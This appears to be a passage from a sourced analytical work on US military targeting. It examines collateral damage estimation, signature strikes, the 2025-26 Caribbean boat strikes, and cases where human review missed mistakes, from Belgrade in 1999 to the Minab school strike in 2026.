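1. The neighbouring house is 40 feet by 30 feet with two floors, which makes 2,400 square feet.
2. About three-quarters of it lies within the 40-metre radius, so the affected area is 1,800 square feet.
3. A table for the region gives the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet in a house of that type. Suppose it is 10 at night and 4 by day.
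4. The analyst applies a casualty factor. This is 0.25 because only the outer half of the circle reaches the house. If any part of the house were in the inner half, the factor would be 1.
5. The night estimate is 1.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5. The day estimate is 1.8 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.8, which becomes 2.

Staff who have watched the house can use their own count instead of the table, but it remains valid only while they keep watching.

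The calculation is crude, even though it uses decimals. If the neighbours' nearest wall were 21 metres from the aiming point, the whole house would be within the circle and the night estimate would be 6. At 19 metres, a corner would fall in the inner half of the circle, the factor would rise from 0.25 to 1, and the estimate would be 24. A two-metre difference cannot really put four times as many people in danger. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

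Analysts do not always have time for the full procedure. In a hurried attack, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew may make a quick estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that increases the risk, and do not usually allow level 4 analysis in it.

### The cutoff value

The analyst then compares the estimate with the non-combatant cutoff value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. The president or the defence secretary can set this value in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. If they don't, the regional commander may set it. If the estimate is above the cutoff, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

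According to McNeal, a planned strike in Iraq in about 2005 needed approval from the defence secretary or above if staff expected 30 or more civilian casualties. Below that number, senior commanders or commanders on the scene could decide. In Afghanistan in about 2010, a planned strike went to the defence secretary if staff expected even one civilian casualty. McNeal adds that, according to some reports, this power later passed to the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan.

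Under these rules, a commander in Iraq could have approved the strike on the bomb maker at either time of day, but the same strike in Afghanistan would have gone to Washington for a decision. If the cutoff had been two, staff would have rated the strike "low" and marked it for daytime only. The Afghan rule was stricter than it sounds because any estimate above zero was rounded up to at least one, so even a small calculated risk to one neighbour sent the decision to Washington.

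The cutoff determined who decided on a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. A strike with 29 expected casualties could be disproportionate if the target was a minor figure, and officials in Washington could approve one with 31. The number mattered because getting a cabinet member's permission took time and effort, and commanders presumably looked first for a way to avoid needing it.

In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, some commanders found the cutoff too strict. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, General Lloyd Austin was known to give flexibility to field commanders who wanted to carry out a strike above their cutoff. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights until that year, objected that without such a number nothing forced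 commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimates were rigorous and that it routinely updated its method.

Both sides had a point. The estimate remained after the cutoff was removed, and a fixed number can start to look like an allowance. But commanders can comply with a rule against "excessive" harm without ever naming a figure, and Holewinski worried that they would.

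### The no-strike list and the lawyer

Staff also check each target against the no-strike list of protected sites. Each regional commander keeps such a list, and staff begin it by searching the intelligence database for certain category codes. One group of codes covers the most sensitive places, including hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Another covers ordinary housing, markets, power stations and food stores. Entries can carry the same kind of Basic Encyclopedia number as targets, so a single filing system records both.

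A school can lose its protection if fighters store weapons in it. The commander may then approve an attack after staff have added a second record with a military code and taken the school off the no-strike list. For a hospital, the Geneva Conventions also require a warning and time to comply. A clinic that nobody had entered, or that somebody had entered as a warehouse, would not appear in the search. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supervises the codes, checks for wrong coordinates, duplicate numbers and mistaken categories. Commanders may add a site before anyone has verified it, and the Joint Chiefs recommend this if the site is at risk.

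The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the instruction, already required analysts to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. An estimate could therefore meet the standard and still miss a family that had moved into an empty building a month earlier.

Analysts asked military lawyers for legal opinions or had them sign off on lists of names, and the lawyers on a commander's staff were among the people consulted on the no-strike list. Before a strike, a lawyer could advise whether the target fell within the rules of engagement, whether the expected harm looked excessive and whose approval the strike needed. The commander made the decision, but the lawyer's advice carried weight because a soldier who broke the rules of engagement could face criminal charges.

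The lawyer also relied on the intelligence staff to establish the facts in the folder. If a folder recorded that a man commanded a Taliban unit, the lawyer could confirm that such a man was a lawful target, but not that he commanded one. A lawyer would normally have had no reason to object to a well-written folder about the wrong man.

McNeal writes that in Afghanistan, once a strike had been approved, the only thing a pilot could decide was not to release the weapon. Air Force leaders told pilots that nobody would discipline them for returning with all their bombs, even if they had disobeyed a ground commander's order.

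### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge the method's limits. It assumes that the weapon will work and land where intended. It ignores people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and it cannot account for a hidden store of explosives going off. On flat, open ground, fragments can travel much further than the tables indicate. Many weapons, including tank guns and aircraft cannon, are exempt because their danger comes from where the rounds land, not from the size of the explosion.

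The largest omission from the collateral damage estimate is whether the target has been correctly identified. The estimate covers who else will be hurt if the target is the right one. Analysts must confirm that somebody has identified the target, but they are not responsible for identifying it themselves. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification.

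According to McNeal's figures for Central Command, fewer than 1 per cent of the planned strikes that followed the method caused civilian casualties. Among those that did, staff had misidentified the target in 70 per cent, a weapon had malfunctioned in 22 per cent, and a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in 8 per cent. The estimate can prevent or predict only the last kind, which would be fewer than 8 in every 10,000 strikes.

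The method may partly explain the low share of deliberate decisions, because moving the aiming point or choosing a smaller bomb removes many dilemmas before they reach a commander. The other figures deserve more caution. They cover planned strikes but not emergency support for troops under fire, which McNeal says was more likely to harm civilians when aircraft attacked compounds. They also depend on the military discovering its own mistakes. If a strike killed a farmer whom staff had mistaken for a fighter, and nobody checked, the strike would be recorded as a success. Misidentifications are the errors most likely to go uncounted, so their true number was probably higher.

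McNeal also suggests that the record gives some support to the CIA's claims to have caused no civilian casualties, especially if the agency used the same method. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2011 that there had been no collateral deaths for nearly a year. But Shaw cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted at least 45 civilian deaths, ten of them children, in 116 CIA strikes in Pakistan over that period.

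Defense Daily quotes an argument that the estimates were sometimes too high, which made commanders hold back, and in other cases might be systematically too low. According to that argument, recalibrating the estimates against results would help with both problems. Recalibration would improve the calculations at levels 1 to 5, but it would do little if the target folder named the wrong person.

### Careful review, or a supply of targets?

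McNeal thinks critics who describe drone pilots as video game players miss most of what happens. Dozens or even hundreds of people contribute to a killing and record their work, and officials are supposed to ask many of the questions critics raise, such as whether a strike will create more enemies. But he is uneasy about what this does to responsibility. With so many people involved, one may spot wrongdoing and report it, but it is equally possible for each to say that he relied on somebody else. Henry Nash, who nominated nuclear targets in the 1950s, described how committees and divided work provided the same comfort.

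Scholars who study the technology are more worried about where the names come from. Weber (2016), in *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, argues that data mining has no natural end point. Programs search records for correlations, whether or not anyone can explain them, and each search produces more data and more possible targets. Weber adds that human and software decisions become so mixed that it is harder to trace how someone became a target. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017), in *Tracking and Targeting*, also criticise the idea of precision. They argue that targeting rarely depends on positively identifying an individual and much more often on profiles and categories, as it did in attacks on people whose names nobody knew. They add that once a state treats the risks it faces as unlimited, its demand for pre-emptive measures grows too.

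McNeal and Weber describe different parts of the system, which is why they seem to contradict each other about whether it leaves a trail. A target folder can record exactly who approved a name and when, without explaining why a search picked out that person among thousands. An inspector could use the folder to find the official who signed, but would need a record of why the search picked that person to find out whether the suspicion was reasonable.

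Weber's claim that databases produce targets is plausible but hard to test, because it rests on the logic of the software and not on a count of names. Suchman and colleagues' main example, a 2007 American helicopter attack in Baghdad in which the crew mistook journalists' cameras for weapons, did not begin with a database. The procedures McNeal describes support the claim better. Every entry in the matrix listed known associates, and every folder ended in requests for more intelligence, so work on one suspect led analysts to others. The list could also refill without software. If one of the ten bomb makers was killed and the group trained a replacement, the replacement was a member of an organised armed group with a skill that counted under the criticality test, and so a candidate for the dead man's place.

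## How did people come to be killed by pattern of behaviour rather than by name?

Kill lists covered only people whom analysts had identified. American drones also killed many people in Pakistan and Yemen who were on no list. They were attacked because of what they were doing, where they were or whom they met. Officials called these attacks signature strikes, and called attacks on named individuals personality strikes. The signature is a set of criteria that anyone might come to fit. *The Future of Drone Strikes* (Vavrichek, 2014), a paper for the research organisation CNA, describes signature strikes as attacks authorised because of behaviour in an area, when nobody knows the identity of the people who may die.

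### From Pakistan to Yemen

The CIA adopted the practice in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, in 2008. Until then, its operators generally had to confirm that a particular leader was present. In February of that year, The New York Times reported that they could now attack a convoy if it looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted a handful of strikes in Pakistan in 2007, 38 in 2008 and 128 in 2010. Nobody outside the government knows exactly how many of these were signature strikes.

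President Obama kept the practice, and in April 2012 newspapers reported that he had also allowed attacks on unidentified suspects in Yemen, under somewhat tighter rules. *Death by Data*, a critical chapter on the drone campaigns published by E-International Relations, repeats a joke that an official told the New York Times about the loose criteria, that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it suspected a terrorist training camp.

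### Building a pattern of life

A pattern of life helped a crew find a named target and choose a moment to fire, but for an unnamed one it was the evidence that he was a target. Drones filmed who came and went at a compound, while satellites and receivers collected calls and the positions of phones. Analysts compared this record with behaviour they associated with militants.

Phone data mattered most where the United States had few informants. According to a leaked military document from 2013, intercepts and other electronic intelligence made up more than half of what analysts collected on targets, and foreign governments with their own aims often supplied this intelligence. Crews frequently located a target by his SIM card. One drone operator described this as going after phones and hoping that the right man was holding them. An official could approve a strike on a named man and the missile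 could kill his cousin, because the crew had identified only the SIM card. In practice, the line between killing by name and killing by pattern of behaviour was not always clear.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, also used software to look for suspects. Its SKYNET program searched Pakistani phone records for suspicious travel, frequent changes of handset, and phones that their owners seldom used or often switched off. Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan, had the highest score. The program marked him as an al-Qaeda courier, but he travelled to meet militants because he was interviewing them.

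Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, found basic faults in the method. The NSA knew of very few real terrorists to train the program on. If it then tested the program on the same people, the program would look far more accurate than it was. Even a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent, which would be excellent in business, meant wrongly flagging about 15,000 people in a country of Pakistan's size. If there were 1,000 real couriers and the program caught them all, 15 out of every 16 people it flagged would be innocent.

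There is no public evidence that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score, and analysts would presumably have looked further into the people the program flagged. But Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, said in 2014 that the country killed people based on metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

### A meeting outside a mosque

In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam in the Yemeni village of Khashamir, preached against al-Qaeda. Soon afterwards three young men came to the village and demanded to speak to him. He agreed to meet them in the open, near the mosque, and took along his relative Waleed, one of the village's two policemen, for protection. Within minutes a drone strike killed all five.

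Faisal bin Ali Jaber, the imam's brother-in-law, was in the village for his son's wedding. He later asked why Yemeni forces had not stopped the three visitors at a checkpoint less than a kilometre away, and why the drone had not fired while they were alone. American officials never answered. In 2014 a Yemeni security official offered the family a bag containing $100,000, said it came from the United States, and refused to put that in writing.

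The strike was probably a signature strike, but nobody can be sure because the government has stayed silent. Either way, a man arguing with militants can look the same from the air as one plotting with them.

### Why "military-age male" mattered

A drone's camera can usually show that someone is an adult man, but not which side he is on. "Military-age male", a loose term for any man old enough to fight, therefore became important in choosing targets and counting the dead.

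In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported, citing several officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. A year later the administration denied assuming that every such man near a target was a combatant.

If the newspaper was right, farmers whom analysts mistook for fighters were recorded as dead fighters, as farmers had been in the Vietnam body counts. The record would then seem to confirm that the signature had correctly identified fighters.

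*Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016), another CNA study, takes the opposite approach, following the legal rule that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. This choice can greatly change the number of civilian deaths recorded. For example, a missile might kill one known militant, two children and seven men whom nobody can identify. The civilian death toll would be two if the unidentified men counted as combatants, but nine if they counted as civilians.

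### Official and independent totals

In its first published count, in July 2016, the Obama administration estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants (117 according to E-International Relations). Independent estimates of civilian deaths ranged from 207, excluding Somalia, to 801. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures, as many as a quarter of those killed under Obama might have been civilians, compared with less than 5 per cent by the official figures.

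The administration argued that it had intelligence that outside groups lacked, and that militants spread false reports. Both points are reasonable, since journalists and researchers relied heavily on local press reports and witnesses, who could mistake a fighter for a civilian. But officials did not say when or where the deaths they counted occurred, so nobody could compare the two sets of records strike by strike. Families like the Jabers could not tell whether their relatives were in the total. Lewis and Vavrichek note that official figures for Pakistan differed significantly from nearly every other estimate, including one in a United Nations report. Secret intelligence is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap when nearly every outside count is higher.

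### Whom did the strikes hit?

Officials usually defended the drone campaigns by pointing to the leaders killed. But in 2013 Jonathan Landay of the McClatchy newspapers obtained classified intelligence reports on 95 CIA strikes in Pakistan in the year to September 2011, and 43 of them had hit groups other than al-Qaeda. Of up to 482 people killed, at least 265 were Afghans, Pakistanis and others whom analysts had only "assessed" to be extremists. According to press accounts, six senior al-Qaeda leaders died in that period, so at most about one strike in 16 killed one.

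These figures weaken the case for the campaign as a way of removing leaders, but they do not show that the other dead were civilians. Many were probably fighters from groups that attacked American troops in Afghanistan. Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing*, quotes the argument that skilled members are slow to replace, but that does not apply to unidentified young men with rifles. A better argument for signature strikes is that they kept everyone in hiding and made attacks harder to plan, and Blank cites reports that al-Qaeda's leaders did have to keep moving. Overall, though, she finds that most studies of targeted killing detect no effect or a harmful one, partly because they set a high bar for success.

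Being able to watch a place for hours did not necessarily make drones more accurate. Vavrichek cites an analysis of strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, which found that drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by manned aircraft. The analysis covered an ordinary battlefield and did not separate out signature strikes, so it does not show how much targeting by signature contributed to those casualties.

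### Which signatures could be lawful?

The law of war does not require attackers to know the names of the people they target. A soldier may shoot someone who is wearing an enemy uniform. Members of al-Qaeda wore no uniform, so attackers had to use people's conduct as evidence of membership instead.

The government argued that the targets belonged to groups with which the United States was at war. It also claimed self-defence against people who posed an imminent threat, though officials did not take "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen. In the best-known analysis of signature strikes, published in 2013, the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that self-defence might justify using force in another country, but that each killing still had to comply with either the law of war or human rights law.

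He then sorted the signatures that the press had reported by whether they could show that a person was a lawful target under the law of war.

| Reported signature | Enough to justify an attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Yes | The person is taking part in the fighting |
| Handling explosives | Yes | The same |
| Transporting weapons | Yes | The same |
| Being a military-age male in an area of terrorist activity | No | Age, sex and place do not show membership |
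| Meeting known militants | No | Relatives, traders and journalists also meet them |
| Travelling armed in a truck in an area that al-Qaeda controls | No | Many civilians there carry guns |
| Travelling in an armed group towards a battle | Possibly | They may or may not be going to fight |
| "Facilitating" the enemy | Possibly | It depends on the kind of help |

Even the clearest signatures depend on what the analyst can see. Handling explosives is sufficient grounds for a strike, but an analyst who sees people loading sacks onto a lorry may be watching farmers with fertiliser. Heller concluded that some signature strikes were plainly lawful, others could never be lawful, and the rest required evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before it fired.

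The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has never ratified it and long disputed the rule on doubt. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Human rights law applies outside armed conflict and permits deliberate killing only when strictly necessary to protect life. Heller thought that most signature strikes allowed by the law of war would violate human rights law. So the legality of a strike in Yemen could depend less on the quality of the pattern-of-life evidence than on whether there was an armed conflict there.

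Courts have not settled the matter. An American appeals court dismissed Faisal bin Ali Jaber's case in 2017 because it raised a political question. One of its judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed with the result but called congressional oversight of the drone programme a "joke". In March 2019 a German court found strong indications that at least some American strikes in Yemen were unlawful, and told the German government to do more to prevent the use of Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, for such attacks. A higher court overturned that ruling in 2020, and Germany's constitutional court rejected Jaber's complaint in 2025.

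### The rules after 2013

In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside war zones would require "near-certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. Officials indicated that signature strikes would gradually end. But the new guidance did not require targets to be identified by name, and it allowed attacks on lawful "terrorist targets" other than identified leaders. In January 2015 the CIA attacked a compound in Pakistan after watching it for hundreds of hours, and killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence it had not detected. The agency also had not known the names of the militants it was targeting.

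President Trump reportedly brought back signature strikes within months of taking office in 2017. President Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and Trump's second administration relaxed them in early 2025. Each president could do this alone because the limits were policy rather than legislation.

### Boats in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 American special forces attacked a boat between Venezuela and Trinidad and killed 11 people. The military has kept attacking alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the human rights group WOLA, counts 63 attacks and 221 deaths in official announcements up to 14 July 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that an attack on 30 November was the 73rd the government had disclosed. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys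 alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that another on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248.

The US Coast Guard still stops such boats, arrests their crews and seizes the cargo as evidence, as it has long done. The military will not explain how it decides which boats to stop and which to destroy. According to Isacson and Walsh, the targeting order that defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued in August 2025 requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males belong to, or are affiliated with, one of 24 groups on a secret list. It does not require anyone to identify the people aboard. Again, sex and age help to define the target, and the order requires less certainty than Obama's rules did.

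"Affiliated" is a loose term. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said briefers told her that an affiliate could be up to three "hops" from a known member. A fisherman whose cousin buys fuel from a man who works for a gang member would be within that distance. The military uses three secret criteria for choosing boats, and Senator Tim Kaine could reveal only that evidence of drugs on board is not one of them. According to press reports, the Justice Department's secret legal opinion treats the cocaine as the target and the deaths as incidental, which is hard to reconcile with criteria that don't require evidence of any cocaine.

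### Are these signature strikes?

Seven government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. *'Enemy KIA'*, a November 2025 CNN report by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, says that briefers spoke of a "target signature" and counted the dead as "enemy KIA", or killed in action. The briefers said they did not know the names of the dead and lacked the evidence to prosecute them. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, explained to CNN that the military presumes a vessel is carrying drugs if it has certain characteristics.

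The Pentagon denies that it is attacking unconfirmed suspects. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Daily Beast that intelligence "did indeed confirm" that the people involved were "narco-terrorists". That claim is about what kind of people they were, and officials could believe it without knowing their names. Signature strikes have always depended on such claims. Some supporters of the campaign accept the comparison with signature strikes and cite Obama's strikes as a precedent.

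The first attack may be an exception. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that all 11 men were on an internal list of people the military could target, according to an NBC report relayed by Common Dreams. But Isacson and Walsh report that officials considered only one of the 11 to be a member of a listed group, and the other ten affiliates. Asked whether any of the men could have been victims of human trafficking, a senior officer on the Joint Staff said they could. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) points out that almost every other attack killed between one and four people, which makes a smuggling boat with 11 aboard unusual. Even if all the men were on the list, that would not settle what they were doing on the boat.

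Coast Guard searches provide some evidence of how often such intelligence is wrong. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found nothing illegal on about one in five of the boats it stopped on suspicion of smuggling. At that rate, about 15 of the first 73 attacks would have hit boats with no contraband. The military may have better or worse evidence than the Coast Guard when it selects targets, but because it destroys the boats, there is seldom anything left to check.

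Reporters have identified only a small share of the dead. The Associated Press learned about nine men from one Venezuelan town, most of whom were crewing a drug boat for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip. They included a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss. Two other men who were killed, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, had told their families in Trinidad that they were coming home from work in Venezuela. Their families are suing the American government. US forces had rescued three survivors by July 2026 and released them all without charge. Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman, told his briefers that they apparently needed less evidence to kill a man than to hold him.

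### The legal case, and a count of zero

The administration argues that it is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels and is acting in self-defence. Hegseth has called the campaign lawful and successful (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). Most independent lawyers disagree. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law, rejects the self-defence claim because smuggling drugs is not an armed attack, and the armed-conflict claim because there has been no sustained fighting between the cartels and the United States. Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore calls the killings extrajudicial executions.

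Even in an armed conflict, a hired boatman would not be a lawful target under the ICRC's test of a continuous combat function. A perfectly accurate signature would show only that someone on a boat was smuggling, whereas a man with explosives in Pakistan might well have been about to attack American troops. This makes the boat strikes harder to defend than the strikes in Pakistan.

The administration treats the conflict as serious enough to permit killing, but it has told Congress that the strikes do not amount to "hostilities", which would have required lawmakers' approval after 60 days. One reason officials gave was that American troops are not in danger.

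In August 2026 the Pentagon gave Congress its annual report on civilian casualties, which has not been published. Two officials told Turse (*Total Whitewash*, 2026) that it counted no civilians among the more than 120 people killed in the boat strikes of 2025. The same report counted 153 civilian deaths in that year's air campaign in Yemen, where the independent Yemen Data Project counted at least 238. The zero for the boat strikes presumably follows from the definition of a combatant, because if every man aboard is an affiliate and every affiliate is a combatant, no strike can kill a civilian.

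The Pentagon's inspector general is examining the campaign. According to PBS's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026), the inquiry will check whether staff followed the six phases of the targeting cycle. They may have, since staff can apply the cycle to an unnamed boat as easily as to an ammunition depot. But they could follow all six phases correctly and still target a boat carrying fishermen, if the criteria they applied in the second phase counted fishermen as affiliates.

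## When did human review catch mistakes, and when did it miss them?

The public rarely hears about the mistakes that review catches. If an analyst notices that a warehouse has become a clinic, staff simply take it off the target list. Mistakes that review misses come to light only when someone can establish what a weapon hit. The best-known cases since 1999 are therefore a biased sample, and they can't be used to estimate how often review fails. But participants, officials and reporters have described who checked what, so the cases can show why review failed.

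### The wrong building in Belgrade

During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. Its commander, General Wesley Clark, demanded 2,000 targets, which according to *Kill Chain* made it easy to justify almost any building's connection to the Yugoslav government. The CIA nominated only one target during the war, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, an arms agency.

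The CIA's analysts had a street address for their target but no coordinates, so they worked out its position from three outdated maps. They chose a building 440 metres from the target, which had housed the Chinese embassy since 1996. On 7 May American bombs hit the building and killed three Chinese journalists.

Several offices had reviewed the target. State Department officials knew that the embassy had moved, but nobody had recorded the move in the military's facilities database, so staff who checked the site against it found no embassy. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the location, according to a New York Times (2026) report on a later strike. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served in the war as a navy intelligence officer, calls this circular reporting. Each review adds a document that the next reviewer treats as confirmation, although everything in the file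 comes from a single source.

Reviewers who all rely on the same source provide much less protection than reviewers who use independent ones. Suppose three reviewers each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a location is wrong. If they use independent sources, the chance that all three miss the error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent. If they all consult the same faulty database, they will all miss it. The file will contain three approvals either way, so the official who signs last cannot tell which kind of review took place.

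On the night of the strike, one intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters to express doubts. The person who took the call asked about collateral damage, which was the wrong question because the bombs were about to hit the wrong building. The analyst could not name a concern, and the strike went ahead. Lindsay wrote in his journal at the time that the result was "an immense error, perfectly packaged".

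Lindsay later studied special operations forces hunting insurgents in Iraq and found that doubts became harder to raise the longer a hunt went on. Once a suspect had a PowerPoint slide, staff kept collecting material about him and seldom went back to the reasons for suspecting him. The units had more systems for building a case against a target than for checking how sound it was. Staff were reluctant to ask whether a man might be a potential ally, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt. These are one observer's impressions of a few units, though he had done the job himself. They suggest why McNeal's approvers might seldom have opened the folder, even though they could in theory.

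### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces tried to kill Saddam Hussein and other senior officials with air strikes. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty of these strikes. The bombs were accurate, but none killed its intended target. Two weeks after the invasion, Garlasco left to join Human Rights Watch, and he soon visited the crater in Iraq of a strike he had helped plan.

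Baker thinks the process moved too fast for anyone to discover that the fifty buildings it hit were the wrong ones. *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch's December 2003 report on the invasion, points to a more specific cause. Planners relied heavily on intercepted satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within about 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,000 square metres, enough for about 80 houses in a Baghdad suburb if each house and garden takes up 400 square metres. A bomb that lands within a few metres of its aiming point doesn't help a planner who has to guess which house to hit.

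Staff could check the weapon, the building and the likely harm to neighbours, but they had no reliable way to check whether the man was inside. More time might not have helped, because a leader who has just made a phone call may leave within the hour. The stronger criticism is that the strikes continued after so many failures. Reliable evidence of who had died came from people who went to the craters. Photographs taken after an attack could show that a house had collapsed but not who had died in it, so the assessment phase gave planners little reason to stop.

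### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 of them and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence staff expected another attack and were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, drone crews followed one for about eight hours. They watched the driver stop at an address they thought suspicious, and saw men load containers, which the crews took for explosives. When the driver parked in a courtyard, the crews fired a missile.

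The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed ten people, including Ahmadi and seven children (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war. The drone video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice. The crews had far more time than the planners of 2003, but they used it to collect details that fitted their suspicion. Each detail also fitted an aid worker's ordinary day, so it should have counted for little. Said recommended putting a separate team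 in the room to argue against the prevailing view.

The military at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "righteous". Within two weeks, New York Times reporters had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews with colleagues. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week later but disciplined no one.

### The military's own assessments

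Few strikes get that kind of attention. In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation led by the reporter Azmat Khan, who had obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The strikes took place during the air war against Islamic State, mostly between 2014 and 2018.

An assessment usually began with a report from a local source, a monitoring group or the military's own staff. Officials looked for a matching strike in their logs and watched any available video. If they found no matching strike, or saw no civilians in the footage, they rejected the report. They accepted 216 reports, about one in six. According to Khan, investigators visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the documents recorded disciplinary action or a finding of wrongdoing.

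This was another form of circular reporting, because the officials judged the strikes mainly from the video and logs of the units that had carried them out. If a crew had not seen a family in a house before the attack, the assessor was unlikely to see them in the recording. Khan and colleagues visited about 100 sites and found many deaths that the military had missed. In July 2016, special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters in the Syrian village of Tokhar. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

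The recorded causes also depended on who investigated. In its assessments, the military attributed 4 per cent of the cases it accepted to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites Khan's team visited, the figure was 17 per cent, and these cases accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan and attributed half to misidentification, and McNeal's figure for planned strikes was higher. These were different wars, and the city battles against Islamic State probably killed more people whom nobody had seen. But misidentifications are also the errors an assessor at headquarters is least likely to find.

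### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had already begun phoning parents to come and collect their children, because bombs were falling on Tehran. Ten minutes before the explosions, one father collected his son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they told him their own father was on his way, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

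The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers nearby disappeared and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, and its walls were painted blue and pink. Missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base, and only the United States used Tomahawks in this war.

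The American government has not admitted responsibility. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, records only an American statement that the attack "correlated" with strikes on the base. In June President Trump said "I don't think it was us". But The New York Times reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that finding and the physical evidence leave little doubt.

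The number of dead is less certain. The early figures came from the Iranian government, which kept most foreign reporters out and shut down the internet.

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times, 11 March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in Reuters (2026) | Not given | 150 students |
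| Prosecutor of Minab, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars has the strongest count, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name from dozens of sources. Its upper estimate is 168. The prosecutor's total includes the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, and it is credible partly because it lowered a figure the state had been using in propaganda. Both counts are lower than the 175 to 180 in *Kill Chain*. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, though many reports describe it as a girls' school. Baker writes that most of the dead were girls, but the prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls.

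### An old entry and a note in another system

Almost everything known about what happened inside the military comes from unnamed officials. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied a code that labelled the building as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates.

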